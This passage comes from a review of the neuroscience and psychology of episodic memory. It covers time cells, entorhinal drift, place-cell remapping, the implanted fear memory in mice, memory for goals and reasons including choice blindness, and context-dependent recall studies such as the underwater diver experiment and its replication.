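A drifting context alone cannot produce the contiguity effect, because it only makes recent words easier to recall. The model must also include a second process, in which recalling a word brings back its context, and this context becomes part of the cue for the next recall.

What comes back has two parts. One is the context in which the person studied the word, which is equally similar to the contexts on either side. The other is *tᵢ*ᴵᴺ, the word's own older associations. These entered the context when the word appeared and then faded, so they are present in the contexts of later words, with a similarity of β × ρᵏ, but not in those of earlier words. For β = 0.6, and with equal weight on the two parts as in Howard and Kahana's simulations, the support for each neighbour is:

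| Position relative to the recalled word | From the study context | From the word's older associations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| One before | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One after | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| Two after | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

The model rescales these totals, but their ratios stay the same. The next word in the list gets 1.6 times as much support as the previous one, so recall tends to move forward.

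Suppose an engineer had carried out the March upgrade in the library example herself. According to the model, remembering the failed test would help her remember going back to version 2, because that came soon afterwards. But the model links events only by how close together in time they happened, so if she had lunch straight after the test failed, remembering the test would also help her remember lunch.

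In the temporal context model, context changes only in response to input, not with the passage of time. An empty delay should therefore cause no forgetting, and Howard and Kahana cite experiments with this result. Rival models include a clock-like signal that keeps changing regardless of what the person is doing. The predictions differ when someone performs an unusual task just before studying a word. In the temporal context model, repeating the task later should help the person recall the word, while a pure clock gives no reason to expect any benefit.

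The model does not explain why people remember the first word of a list unusually well. Its context also fades at a single rate, so almost nothing is left after 20 steps of the example. But recency and contiguity appear over both short and long periods. Howard describes later models that keep a *scale-invariant* history, which covers many timescales at once and becomes less precise further back in time.

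The psychologist Douglas Hintzman raises a more basic objection. People in these experiments know that a test is coming, so a word may remind them of earlier words while they are still studying. These links could produce the contiguity effect without any drifting context. *RECAPP-XPR*, which presents a smartphone app for memory experiments over longer periods, proposes a good test, in which people see the words with no reason to rehearse them.

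Recordings from the human brain give the model some support. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*, a review, describes a study by Jeremy Manning and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes placed in or on the brain. When a person recalled a word, the pattern of activity resembled the patterns recorded while they studied nearby words in the list, and the resemblance weakened with distance from the recalled word. This is consistent with a word bringing back its context, but the activity may accompany recall without causing it.

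### Neurons that fire at particular moments

Most of the evidence about time in the brain comes from recordings, which can show that a neuron's firing correlates with time or with good memory, but not that it contributes to memory. To show that, researchers have to change the firing and see whether memory changes too.

The best-known recordings are of *time cells*. In *Hippocampal “time cells” bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events*, MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues (2011) trained rats to remember an object during a delay. A rat investigated one of two objects, spent about 10 seconds in an empty area, and then reached a pot of scented sand. The rat could dig up a reward if the scent belonged with the object; otherwise it had to leave the sand alone and collect its reward elsewhere. The rats chose correctly 77% of the time.

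Nothing happened during the wait, but 175 of the 333 CA1 neurons the team recorded were active, and each typically fired at a particular moment. One neuron might fire after two seconds and another after seven, and together they covered the whole wait. Neurons that fired later also fired for longer, so the code became less precise as the wait went on. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* reports a similar loss of precision, which fits the scale-invariant models well.

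A place cell can look like a time cell. If a rat follows the same path on every trial, a neuron that responds to the far wall will fire at about the same time each trial. MacDonald and colleagues therefore compared moments when the rat was in the same position. About half of the neurons (87 of 167) still fired differently depending on the time, although most neurons carried information about both time and place. In the later study of logarithmic compression, the rats ran on a treadmill during the delay and hardly changed position after the first two seconds, and 159 of 625 neurons were time cells.

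MacDonald and colleagues then roughly doubled the wait for three rats. Of the 80 neurons that were active during the wait, 51 changed in a way that neither a fixed clock nor one stretched to fit the longer wait could explain. Some stopped firing, some started, and some fired at a different moment. Most of the 51 kept their new pattern through a third block of trials, even though two of the rats had returned to the original wait by then. These neurons seem to represent something more like "five seconds into this particular kind of wait" than just five seconds of elapsed time.

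In *Time cells in the human hippocampus and entorhinal cortex support episodic memory*, Umbach, Kantak and colleagues (2020) looked for time cells in 27 patients with epilepsy who were doing free recall. Each list had 12 or 15 words and took 30 to 40 seconds. The patients then did arithmetic for 20 seconds before recalling about a quarter of the words. Of 509 neurons, 79 fired at a consistent point while the patients studied the lists, and 60 fired at a consistent point during recall. Only 16 neurons did both, and when they fired during study was unrelated to when they fired during recall.

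The team also divided the 79 neurons into those that fired at about the same time in every list and those that were less regular. The more regular neurons came from sessions in which patients were more likely to recall neighbouring words together. Regular firing was not associated with grouping words by meaning, so the link seems to be specific to time. It was also not clearly associated with recalling more words overall.

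This is a correlation across sessions, and greater alertness might have produced both the steadier neurons and the more orderly recall. A neuron that fires ten seconds into every list can help place a word within its list, but it cannot distinguish Monday's list from Tuesday's.

Experiments that interfere with the brain have so far shown a weaker link between time cells and memory than recordings might suggest. In *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval*, researchers used light to disturb a rhythm in the hippocampus. The animals' memory got worse, but the neurons' codes for place and time survived. An intact time code is not enough for good memory, at least in that task. The experiment does not show that the time code is irrelevant, because the stimulation also directly affected about 6% of the neurons, which could explain the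 memory problem.

### Slow drift in the entorhinal cortex

Time cells have another weakness as a basis for episodic memory. Researchers usually find them in animals that have been through the same wait many times, but most events happen once, without training, and may last seconds or hours. Tsao, Sugar and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating time from experience in lateral entorhinal cortex*, looked for a signal that would work under these conditions.

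The researchers studied the lateral entorhinal cortex, which is part of the route that carries information about objects to the hippocampus. Rats wandered freely in a box for 12 trials, with a break after each. The walls were black on some trials and white on others, in a mixed order, so that the colour did not indicate the time. The session lasted more than an hour.

In the lateral entorhinal cortex, the activity of 20% of neurons depended on time alone, typically because their firing rose or fell steadily over minutes or longer. The same was true of 2% of neurons in CA3 and 4.5% in the medial entorhinal cortex, which carries information about places. The researchers then trained a program to use the activity of many neurons to identify which of the 24 trials and breaks a ten-second sample came from. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. With equal numbers of neurons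 from each region, it was right 46% of the time for the lateral entorhinal cortex, 26% for the medial entorhinal cortex and 20% for CA3.

The program was almost as accurate without all the neurons that clearly depended on time. Information about time therefore seems to be spread across the whole population, much as it is across the whole vector in the temporal context model. When the team used the program to identify shorter stretches of time, its wrong answers were mostly neighbouring stretches, which suggests that the activity changed gradually.

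To test whether the region contains a clock or its activity drifts because the animal's experience keeps changing, Tsao and colleagues had rats run a figure-eight track repeatedly, alternating between left and right turns. If the region contained a clock, the program should have identified the trial as well on the track as in the box. It was correct only 11% of the time, compared with 22% for matched data from the box and 5% for guessing. It was much better at telling how far into a trial the rat was, at 45% on the track compared with 18% in the box and 17% for guessing. The activity repeated from lap to lap when the laps were alike, which fits drift caused by changing experience better than a clock.

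This result agrees well with the temporal context model, in which events drive the drift. It may also explain why people find it hard to tell one ordinary commute from another. However, the researchers had trained the program on samples from every trial and break. Its success shows that the rat's brain activity differed between these periods and carried some information about their order, but not that the rat used this information to remember anything.

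Takehara-Nishiuchi (2022), in *Neuronal Code for Episodic Time in the Lateral Entorhinal Cortex*, notes that disrupting the lateral entorhinal cortex impairs rodents' performance on various tests of episodic memory. This is causal evidence that the region matters for memory, but the region also handles information about objects and surroundings, and losing either kind could explain the impairment.

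In people, Umbach and colleagues found steadily rising or falling activity in 25 of 51 entorhinal neurons and 158 of 458 hippocampal neurons. They could not rule out that some of these neurons reflected tiredness or the expectation that a list was about to end, though they point out that such gradual changes could also help to mark time. There is much less evidence for longer periods. *A Passage of Time Signal in the Human Brain* (van Wassenhove, Kanter and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which two people were scanned on 30 consecutive days. Patterns of connectivity involving the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus were less alike the further apart two days were. Because the study scanned only two people, both at rest, it cannot show whether this drift helps anyone remember which day something happened.

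In the temporal context model, faster drift (a larger β) makes successive events easier to distinguish but weakens the links between them, so it does not always improve memory. *Changing temporal context in human temporal lobe promotes memory of distinct episodes* compares two groups of patients. In the group that learned separate pairs of words, which people need to keep apart, memory was better when brain activity drifted faster. The relationship was significantly different in the group that did free recall. This difference makes sense because free recall benefits from links between neighbouring words, but this study, too, did not manipulate the rate of drift to test its effect.

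### Learning what comes next

People often know when something happened only by knowing what came before and after it. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024) studied how neurons come to encode this kind of order in 17 patients with epilepsy. For each patient, they chose six pictures that had already drawn strong responses from individual neurons and assigned them to the six corners of a pyramid-shaped network.

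At first the pictures appeared in a mixed order. During the next six phases, each picture could be followed only by one directly linked to it in the network. In the last phase the order was mixed again. The patients did other tasks throughout, such as saying whether a picture was a mirror image, and none reported noticing a network. But in the last phase they responded more slowly when a picture was not directly linked to the one before it, so they had learned something about the order.

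The responses of some neurons also changed to reflect the rule. A neuron that initially responded to one picture came to respond more to the pictures linked with it and less to the original one. The team found 55 such neurons in the hippocampus (16% of those studied there) and 42 in the entorhinal cortex (20%), modestly more than chance would produce. The changed responses persisted in the last phase, when the order of the pictures no longer followed the rule.

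The combined activity of all the neurons was also enough to reconstruct the network, but the reconstruction placed the three inner pictures, which tended to appear close together in time, too near one another. Tacikowski and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent both the layout and which pictures are likely to appear soon. They also link learning to rapid replay, in which neurons spontaneously fired in an order that matched sequences the patient had seen.

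These neurons differ from those of Rey and colleagues, which responded to a person in the same way in every story. A story gives a person a new setting, whereas the network made certain pictures reliable predictors of others. Over many repetitions, the patients learned which pictures usually follow others, for example that the policeman usually comes before the actress. This knowledge is closer to semantic memory and does not help anyone remember which of the two appeared first on a particular day, so the result is weaker evidence about episodic memory than it may seem.

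In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, patients learned a picture story and had to recall its items in the right order. Concept cells became active again during sleep, but their activity reflected the story's contents and not the sequence. The two studies used different tasks and looked at different kinds of replay, so they do not contradict each other. But the human brain evidently does not always replay the order of events when it replays their contents.

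### When, or how long ago?

The standard evidence that an animal can remember when something happened comes from Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson's scrub jays, which looked for worms 4 hours after hiding food and for peanuts after 124 hours. The birds' choices certainly depended on time. But a jay could judge whether a worm had rotted from how long ago it hid the worm, without placing the event at any point in the past. It might only need to sense that one memory is older than another.

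A later experiment by Clayton and colleagues showed that the birds' knowledge was flexible. After the jays hid food, but before they could go back for it, they learned that this kind of food spoiled sooner than they had thought. They changed where they searched to match, so they had not just attached "go back" or "stay away" to each hiding place at the start. However, they could still have applied the new rule to the age of the memory.

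*Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes experiments in which a rat meets one set of objects, later a second set, and finally a mixture of the two. If the objects are in their old positions, the rat spends longer on those it met earlier. It evidently has some record of which objects it met more recently, but the older objects may just feel less familiar.

William Roberts and colleagues tested the two possibilities against each other in 2008. Earlier work had shown that rats in a maze would return to the place where they had found chocolate if chocolate reappeared there after four hours but not after half an hour. Those rats, like the jays, could rely on the length of the delay. Roberts and colleagues used three groups of rats. To predict whether a favourite food would be back, one group could use only *when* they had found it, another only *how long ago*,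 and the third both. Only the groups that could use how long ago succeeded. Roberts and colleagues concluded that this kind of memory in rats differs qualitatively from human episodic memory.

The conclusion may be too strong. In 2009 Wenyi Zhou and Jonathon Crystal kept the delay constant and made chocolate reappear at only one time of day, either morning or afternoon. Their rats learned to use the time of day. However, an animal can get the time of day from its body clock. Remembering that it found the chocolate in the morning is more than a sense of how long ago that was, but it does not identify which morning.

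The temporal context model shows why knowing how long ago an event happened doesn't require knowing when it happened. The similarity between the present context and an old one, such as 0.33, indicates roughly how much has happened since, but nothing else about the old event. To work out when the event happened, a person has to recall its context and find something in it that they can date, such as the flat they were living in. Nobody has shown that a jay does this, and the birds in the original experiment had no reason to, because only the age of the worms mattered.

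### Maps of different places

Research on place began earlier and has gone further. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971. Different cells fire in different parts of a box, so a researcher can tell roughly where a rat is from the firing of a few dozen. Niediek and Bain (2014), in *Human single-unit recordings reveal a link between place-cells and episodic memory*, note that researchers later found similar neurons in patients moving through a virtual environment on a screen.

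To record where an event happened, the brain has to represent both the room and the position within it. Place cells can do this because they *remap*, or change their firing, when the surroundings change. Stefan Leutgeb and colleagues (2005) distinguished two forms of remapping in rats. When the box stayed where it was but changed in colour or shape, the neurons kept firing at the same positions inside it, but many fired much more or much less than before. When the rat went into identical boxes in two different rooms, the firing in one room did not predict the firing in the other. A neuron that was active in the corner of the first box might fire in the middle of the second or not at all.

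This arrangement would be useful for episodic memory. Within one room, where a neuron fires can indicate the place, while how strongly it fires varies with what is different about the occasion. Between rooms, a largely separate set of active neurons keeps the two places from being confused, as pattern separation should. The arrangement also resembles what time cells did when the wait became longer, for which MacDonald and colleagues coined the word "re-timing" by analogy with remapping.

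Recordings show that a rat's neurons fire differently in two rooms, a change called remapping. Rats can also remember which room is which, but recordings alone cannot show whether that memory depends on remapping.

### Attaching a fear to the wrong room

Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues (2013) made that connection by controlling the neurons directly. They used genetically altered mice whose neurons started to make a light-sensitive protein when active, but only while the mice were off a certain drug. The researchers could therefore mark the neurons active during a chosen period and later make them fire by shining light into the brain.

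On the first day, a mouse explored box A, where nothing unpleasant happened, and the researchers marked the neurons in its dentate gyrus that were active there. They then gave it the drug to prevent further marking. The next day, they put the mouse in box B and shocked its feet while using light to activate the neurons from box A.

When the mouse went back to box A, where it had never been shocked, it froze in fear more than mice in the control groups did. It showed no such increase in a third box, C, so the procedure had not made it more fearful everywhere.

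This is causal evidence, unlike the recordings of time cells and entorhinal drift. Activating a particular set of neurons during an event was enough to connect the event with the place those neurons had responded to. The researchers supplied the content (a shock) in one place and the context by activating the neurons artificially, and the mouse's brain bound the two together.

The same procedure did not work when the researchers marked neurons in CA1, where the neurons active in two different boxes overlapped much more than in the dentate gyrus. Using light to activate neurons that belong to both boxes cannot represent just one of them. The failure therefore fits the dentate gyrus's role in pattern separation.

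Ramirez and colleagues called the result a false memory, but freezing shows only that the mouse had come to fear box A. A person can be afraid of a place without remembering any event there, and the mouse cannot report whether it recalled a shock. The marked neurons were those active during the visit, so they may have responded to the smell of the box or to what the mouse was doing as well as to the place. The experiment shows that these neurons can supply the context of a fear, but not which part of the context they represent.

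### Objects and locations in people

Researchers cannot alter and mark neurons in patients in this way, so the human evidence about place consists mainly of recordings. In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) recorded 3,681 units in 13 patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe. A patient saw several pictures, each in one square of a nine-square grid, and tapped each picture to confirm seeing it. After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the patient saw each picture again below an empty grid and tapped the square where it had been. The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that patients were right about half the time, which provided many remembered and forgotten locations to compare.

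Many neurons in the amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex responded to particular pictures. These picture neurons, most of which were probably concept cells, fired more when a picture first appeared if the patient later remembered its location. In the parahippocampal cortex, an early stage of the pathway that carries information about places, 8.8% of the neurons responded to particular squares of the grid. These location neurons also fired more on trials that the patient later remembered, and the difference was larger than for the picture neurons. Neurons that responded to neither pictures nor squares showed little or no difference.

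In the hippocampus, the picture neurons showed extra activity roughly 0.5 to 0.8 seconds after the picture appeared. The location neurons showed it after more than a second, around the time of the tap. Mackay and colleagues suggest that strong activity in the picture neurons makes the brain more likely to connect them with the location neurons. They see the picture neurons as possible pointers of the kind described in indexing theory.

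Attention could plausibly explain this result instead. A patient who looks carefully at a picture may have stronger responses to both the picture and its square, and may also remember the location better, without the firing itself forming the memory. Patients took slightly longer to tap the pictures whose locations they later forgot, which could mean that they were paying less attention. The team found no difference in these neurons during the 15 seconds of counting, and so no sign that the neurons kept the remembered locations active until the test.

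The position of a square on a screen is also a very small part of what people mean by where something happened. All nine squares were in the same hospital room, and the patient could see them all at once. Remapping between rooms and the false fear in mice involve whole environments, so it is unclear whether the location neurons play any part in remembering a place like a café in Rome.

The experiment also doesn't show how the brain links a picture to its square. If a patient saw a boat in the top left square and a lamp in the bottom right one, the neurons for both pictures and both squares would all be active within seconds, and the brain would need some way to link the boat to the correct square. The delayed firing that Bausch and colleagues found between picture and question neurons may be a trace of such a link.

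## Whether human memory records why an event happened

In June, the developer could know when and where the March upgrade failed and still not know why anyone went back to version 2. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Position* that episodic memory includes the reason too, binding an event to when, where and why a person encountered it.

"Why" can mean several things. Suppose the engineer did the upgrade herself, and a colleague asks why she went back to version 2. She could give the *cause* ("the test failed"), her *goal* ("I wanted the service running by the evening") or her *justification* ("an outage would cost us more than an old library does").

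A person's goal is in her mind during an event, so her brain could bind the goal to the event much as it binds the place where the event happened. Causation is a relation between two events, and she may work out only later what caused this one. Her justification for a decision is a claim about her own thinking, and she could produce a sensible one even if it played no part in the decision.

In each case, she may have stored the answer at the time, or she may be rebuilding it now from what she knows about servers and herself. The two are hard to tell apart because a rebuilt answer is often correct.

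### Goals

The best evidence about goals comes from rats that run through the same place on the way to different destinations. In *Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes*, Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues (2000) recorded neurons in rats that ran up the central stem of a T-shaped maze and alternated between left and right turns. After the team allowed for small differences in speed, heading and position, two-thirds of the neurons fired differently on the stem depending on the turn. Without those controls the figure was 94%, according to *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*, a review of such neurons by Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023).

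But a rat that alternates always comes from one side before turning to the other, so the neurons might have been responding to where it had been rather than where it was about to go.

Ferbinteanu and Shapiro (2003), in *Prospective and Retrospective Memory Coding in the Hippocampus*, separated the two with a plus-shaped maze. Each trip started in the north or south arm, in mixed order. The food stayed at the end of the east or west arm until the rat had chosen correctly on nine of ten trials, and then the experimenters moved it to the other. A rat in the south arm could therefore be heading east or west, and a rat in the east arm could have come from the north or the south. Rats with damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connecting the hippocampus to other regions, chose correctly at close to chance, so the task depends on the hippocampal system.

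The researchers counted *place fields*, the spots where particular neurons fire, and asked how many appeared on only one of the two trips through an arm:

| | Start arms (same place, different destination) | Goal arms (same place, different origin) |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that depended on the trip | 58% | 69% |
| The same, by a more demanding test | 35% | 56% |
| Share of these that lost the difference on error trials | 72% | 51% |

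Neurons thus reflected the past and future of a trip. Some continued to signal the rat's origin even when it went into the wrong arm first and had to turn back, so they were not just tracking a fixed sequence of movements. The loss of the signal on error trials suggests it matters for performance. But on those trials, firing in the start arm did not reliably predict which arm the rat would enter.

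It is less clear that the neurons active in the start arms represented a goal. Duvelle and colleagues point out that a rat heading for food in the east also has a planned route, an action to perform ("turn right") and perhaps a belief about the current state of the task, and in most mazes all of these change together. When experimenters gave rats two routes to the same food and rewarded only one at a time, neurons still fired differently depending on the route, so the goal can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, a delay before each run made the T-maze task depend on the hippocampus, yet hardly any neurons distinguished left from right while the rat was on the stem, although many did during the delay. The hippocampus may have passed the decision on to other regions before the rat set off.

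In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) changed rats' goal while keeping their path the same. They trained the rats to run along a straight track with ten identical water wells. The rats always collected water at both ends and at one well in the middle. The middle well was the same in the first and third blocks of trials and different in the second.

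Most place-coding neurons kept the same field throughout, but many changed how strongly they fired when the middle goal changed. The combined activity of all the neurons differed about twice as much between the first and second blocks as between the first and third. Slow drift should have produced the opposite, because the first and third blocks were further apart in time. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a region that links the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, weakened the goal signal but left the code for place intact.

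In the third block, the old pattern partly returned while the rats were pursuing the old goal again. This looks like reinstatement of a goal, but no rat had to remember later what its goal had been. The nearest equivalent in people is probably the neurons Bausch and colleagues recorded that responded to task questions such as "Bigger?". The recordings show that information about a current aim reaches the hippocampus during an event, so the hippocampus could store it with the event. They don't show whether the aim can be recalled afterwards.

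### The works cited for "why"

Pink and colleagues cite three works to support their statement about when, where and why, largely from the same tradition of research on places and events. The oldest is John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's 1978 book on the hippocampus as a cognitive map. Ferbinteanu and Shapiro note that O'Keefe and Nadel meant their theory to cover episodic memory, which the book describes as "the representation of experiences within a specific context". The book covers place more than any other kind of context.

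The other two are a 2014 article by Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen and a 2015 work by Eichenbaum. Eichenbaum argued for many years that the hippocampus relates events to one another in a "memory space", in which physical space is only one kind of relation. This theory allows for reasons too, since a hippocampus that can link a smell to the one before it could presumably link a decision to the reason for it.

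The theory can accommodate memory for reasons, but that is not evidence that the brain stores them. Much of the support for the theory comes from rats, which can show researchers where they are heading but can't explain why. The cited work makes a reasonable case that the brain stores goals, and relations between events in general. It is weak support for the kind of "why" that Pink and colleagues seem to want most, since their examples of what an agent should remember include the past reasoning behind a decision.

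### Causes

Psychologists have studied memory for causes mainly with stories. In 1985 Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek mapped the causal links in simple stories, counting one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. People remembered events with many causal links better than events with few, and judged them more important.

Hongmi Lee and Janice Chen found much the same in 2022 with short films, which people watched in a brain scanner and then retold. People were more likely to retell events with stronger causal links to the rest of the film, and events that resembled others in meaning. The hippocampus also responded more strongly at the boundaries of these well-connected events.

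Such results show that causal structure helps recall, but it could do so even if people stored no causes. An event with many links can come to mind through many other events. Someone retelling a film can also infer a cause from general knowledge. A viewer who remembers a cat on the table and then broken glass on the floor can guess what broke the glass without having stored it. To distinguish stored causes from inferred ones, an experiment would need causes that nobody could guess. Real decisions often have such causes, such as a test that failed on one server and passed on all the others.

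In 2021, Brendan Cohn-Sheehy and colleagues studied memory closer to the moment of storage by scanning people's brains as they listened to stories. Minor characters in the stories each appeared in two events, far apart. For some characters the two events formed one coherent story, and for others they were unrelated. Hippocampal activity was more alike across the two events when they formed one story. The same character appeared in both events either way, so a shared character alone could not explain the difference. When people recalled the stories a day later, the hippocampus contributed more to detailed recall of the events that had formed one story.

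The temporal context model, in which only closeness in time links events, would not predict this difference. But the parts of a coherent story also share a theme and usually a character's goal, so the experiment does not show that the hippocampus represents one event as the cause of another.

### Justifications

A 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the case against trusting the reasons people give famous. In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

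In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

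The researchers asked these people for their reasons straight away, before they could forget them. The students even remembered the event that had influenced them, but they were unaware of its influence, so a note written on the spot would have contained the same mistake. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people know about their own thinking than of what memory preserves.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) observed that although *Telling More Than We Can Know* was famous, no experimental programme had continued its work. It proposed doing so with *choice blindness*, the method used in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). That study showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of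 the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Across 354 of these trials, people noticed the swap immediately 13% of the time, and no more than 26% of the time when later reports are included. They were no less likely to notice a swap when the two faces were similar. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations for real choices.

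Some people praised features that only the wrong face had, so they must have made up the reason after the swap. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. They apparently still remembered their original reason, although they had not noticed the swap.

Politeness towards the experimenter might explain some of the silence about false feedback, but Vogel found in a thesis on choice blindness that people still miss it even when told to look for it. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people made the opposite error and confidently rejected the face they had wanted, because they had reached it through the wrong action. Their later preferences also changed, so a mistaken belief about a past choice can affect the next one.

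Choice blindness shows that people can fluently and sincerely justify a decision they never made. It is weaker evidence that people who do remember a decision have lost the reason for it. Someone who has forgotten which face they picked can only explain why they would have picked the one in their hand. The choices also took seconds and had no consequences, so many participants may never have had a reason they could put into words, whereas the engineer probably spent an hour weighing an outage against an old library.

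### In defence of people's reasons

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) re-examines the stocking study and argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal. The argument has some merit, because a single shopper could not have observed the effect of position, which appears only when a researcher compares many shoppers. She might still have been right that she compared the stockings for softness and thought the last pair felt best.

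The strongest data on this side come from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices.

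On average, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films (1 would be perfect agreement). Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and earned money for accuracy, were worse at working out the weights than the person who made the choices. So people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour, as an outsider would. People were worse at describing their method of choosing, which 35% to 47% reported correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing.

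Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and questioned them as soon as they finished. The questions were also about a pattern across 100 choices. An answer such as "I care mostly about size" is general knowledge about oneself, which is closer to semantic memory. A person could report it accurately without knowing why they turned down the 37th home.

Another team went back to single choices and repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After some of the swapped choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and, without ever asking "why", led the student back in memory to the moment of choosing. The interviewer prompted the student to hear the question again and see the two pictures as they had first appeared, then asked what happened next. Students eventually detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview, compared with 33% without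 one.

The study was small, and the interviewer knew which photographs were false. Detecting a swap also shows only that a student remembered the face, and nobody could check the students' much longer accounts of how they had chosen. Still, many of them evidently had a memory of their choice that they would not have recalled if they had only been shown the wrong photograph and asked "why".

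## How contextual cues bring back memories in people

Many students in the face experiment noticed a swapped photograph only after an interviewer had helped them think back to the moment they chose. They had kept the memory but needed a better cue to retrieve it. Psychologists have studied such cues since at least the 1930s, mostly with lists of words, and have good evidence that a cue works best when it fits what the person stored. They have found it much harder to show that people remember more when they return to the place where they learned something.

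### Recalling a word without recognising it

In the 1960s, many psychologists thought that people recall a word in two steps. A cue brings several candidates to mind, and the person then recognises the right one. According to this *generate-recognise* theory, "table" should help someone recall "chair" even if "table" wasn't on the list they studied, because "table" makes people think of "chair".

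Thomson and Tulving challenged this in 1970. People in their experiments studied each word beside a weakly related one. The weakly related word later helped them a great deal in recalling the studied word, but a strongly related word that had not been on the list did not. The researchers concluded that a cue works only if the person stored the word in relation to it, however strongly the two are linked. This is the strict form of the encoding specificity principle.

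A 1973 experiment made the principle famous. Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory* describes how people studied pairs such as "train–BLACK" and tried to remember the word in capitals. The experimenters then gave them a word strongly related to the target, such as "white", and asked what words it brought to mind. Many people wrote "black", but when they had to mark which of their own words came from the list, they often left "black" unmarked. When the experimenters then gave them "train", they recalled "black".

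Recognition varied widely from word to word. Between 13 and 21 people wrote down each of the words "cold", "light", "high", "short" and "water", but none of them recognised these as words from the list. Other words, such as "queen" and "wash", had recognition rates above 50%.

This is hard to explain with generate-recognise theory. If recognition is the second step of recall, as the theory holds, nobody should be able to recall a word they can't recognise.

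People probably store a particular sense of a word. "Black" beside "train" may suggest soot and steam engines, while "black" beside "white" is just a colour. People recognised "weak" well after studying it beside "brave" and later producing it in response to "strong", and both cues bring out much the same sense. In a further test using names that refer to only one person, such as Kierkegaard, people failed to recognise just 1.4% of the names they could recall. Generate-recognise theory can therefore still hold if people recognise meanings rather than strings of letters.

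The strict form of encoding specificity is probably too strong. In 1975 Leo Postman found that strong cues helped people recall words even when the cues had been absent during study. A defender can reply that people may have silently thought of "white" while studying "black", but this makes the principle very hard to test, because the main way to find out what a person stored is to see which cues work. Most psychologists came to accept a looser version, in which a cue works better the more it overlaps with what the person stored. That version implies surroundings should matter too.

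### Divers on land and underwater

Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-dependent memory in two natural environments*, tested this on members of a university diving club near Oban in Scotland. Each diver listened to lists of 36 unrelated words, either sitting at the water's edge or about six metres down. Four minutes later they had two minutes to write down as many words as they could, in the same place or the other one. Sixteen divers completed all four combinations, one per session. They recalled, on average, this many words:

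| | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Divers recalled nearly 50% more words when they stayed in the place where they had learned them. Neither place was significantly better overall.

But changing places meant getting into or out of the water, and that disruption alone might have caused forgetting. Godden and Baddeley therefore ran a second experiment, in which other divers both learned and recalled on land. On one of two occasions, they also swam and dived during the four-minute wait. They recalled 8.7 words after the dive and 8.4 without it, so the dive did no measurable harm. This result is less reassuring because even the undisturbed divers did no better than divers in the first experiment who had changed places. Godden and Baddeley suggested that less experienced volunteers and noise from other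 diving groups had lowered the scores. Conditions were hard to control in the first experiment too.

Textbooks have described the result for decades, but Murre (2021) found no published replication and reported an attempt at one in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*. Sixteen divers learned and recalled words in and beside a heated indoor pool in Amsterdam, 1.8 metres deep, while a television crew filmed them. They remembered more of the words they had learned on land, wherever they recalled them. They recalled words learned underwater better on land than underwater, the opposite of the original finding. After Murre (2022) corrected the statistical analysis in an addendum, the effect of the place of recall depended significantly on the place of learning (p = 0.017), but still not in the way Godden and Baddeley had found.

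The replication differed from the original in ways that could matter. It used a warm pool, which is more like dry land than the sea off Scotland is. All the divers left their location and came back during the wait, even when they learned and recalled the words in the same place. They also did all four lists in about an hour and a half, so words from earlier lists could have interfered with later ones.

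However, Murre had calculated that the original effect was large enough to give an exact repetition with 16 divers a more than 99.9% chance of detecting it. Since the effect disappeared in a swimming pool, it is at least much more fragile than it appeared in the original study.

### Why the effect is usually small

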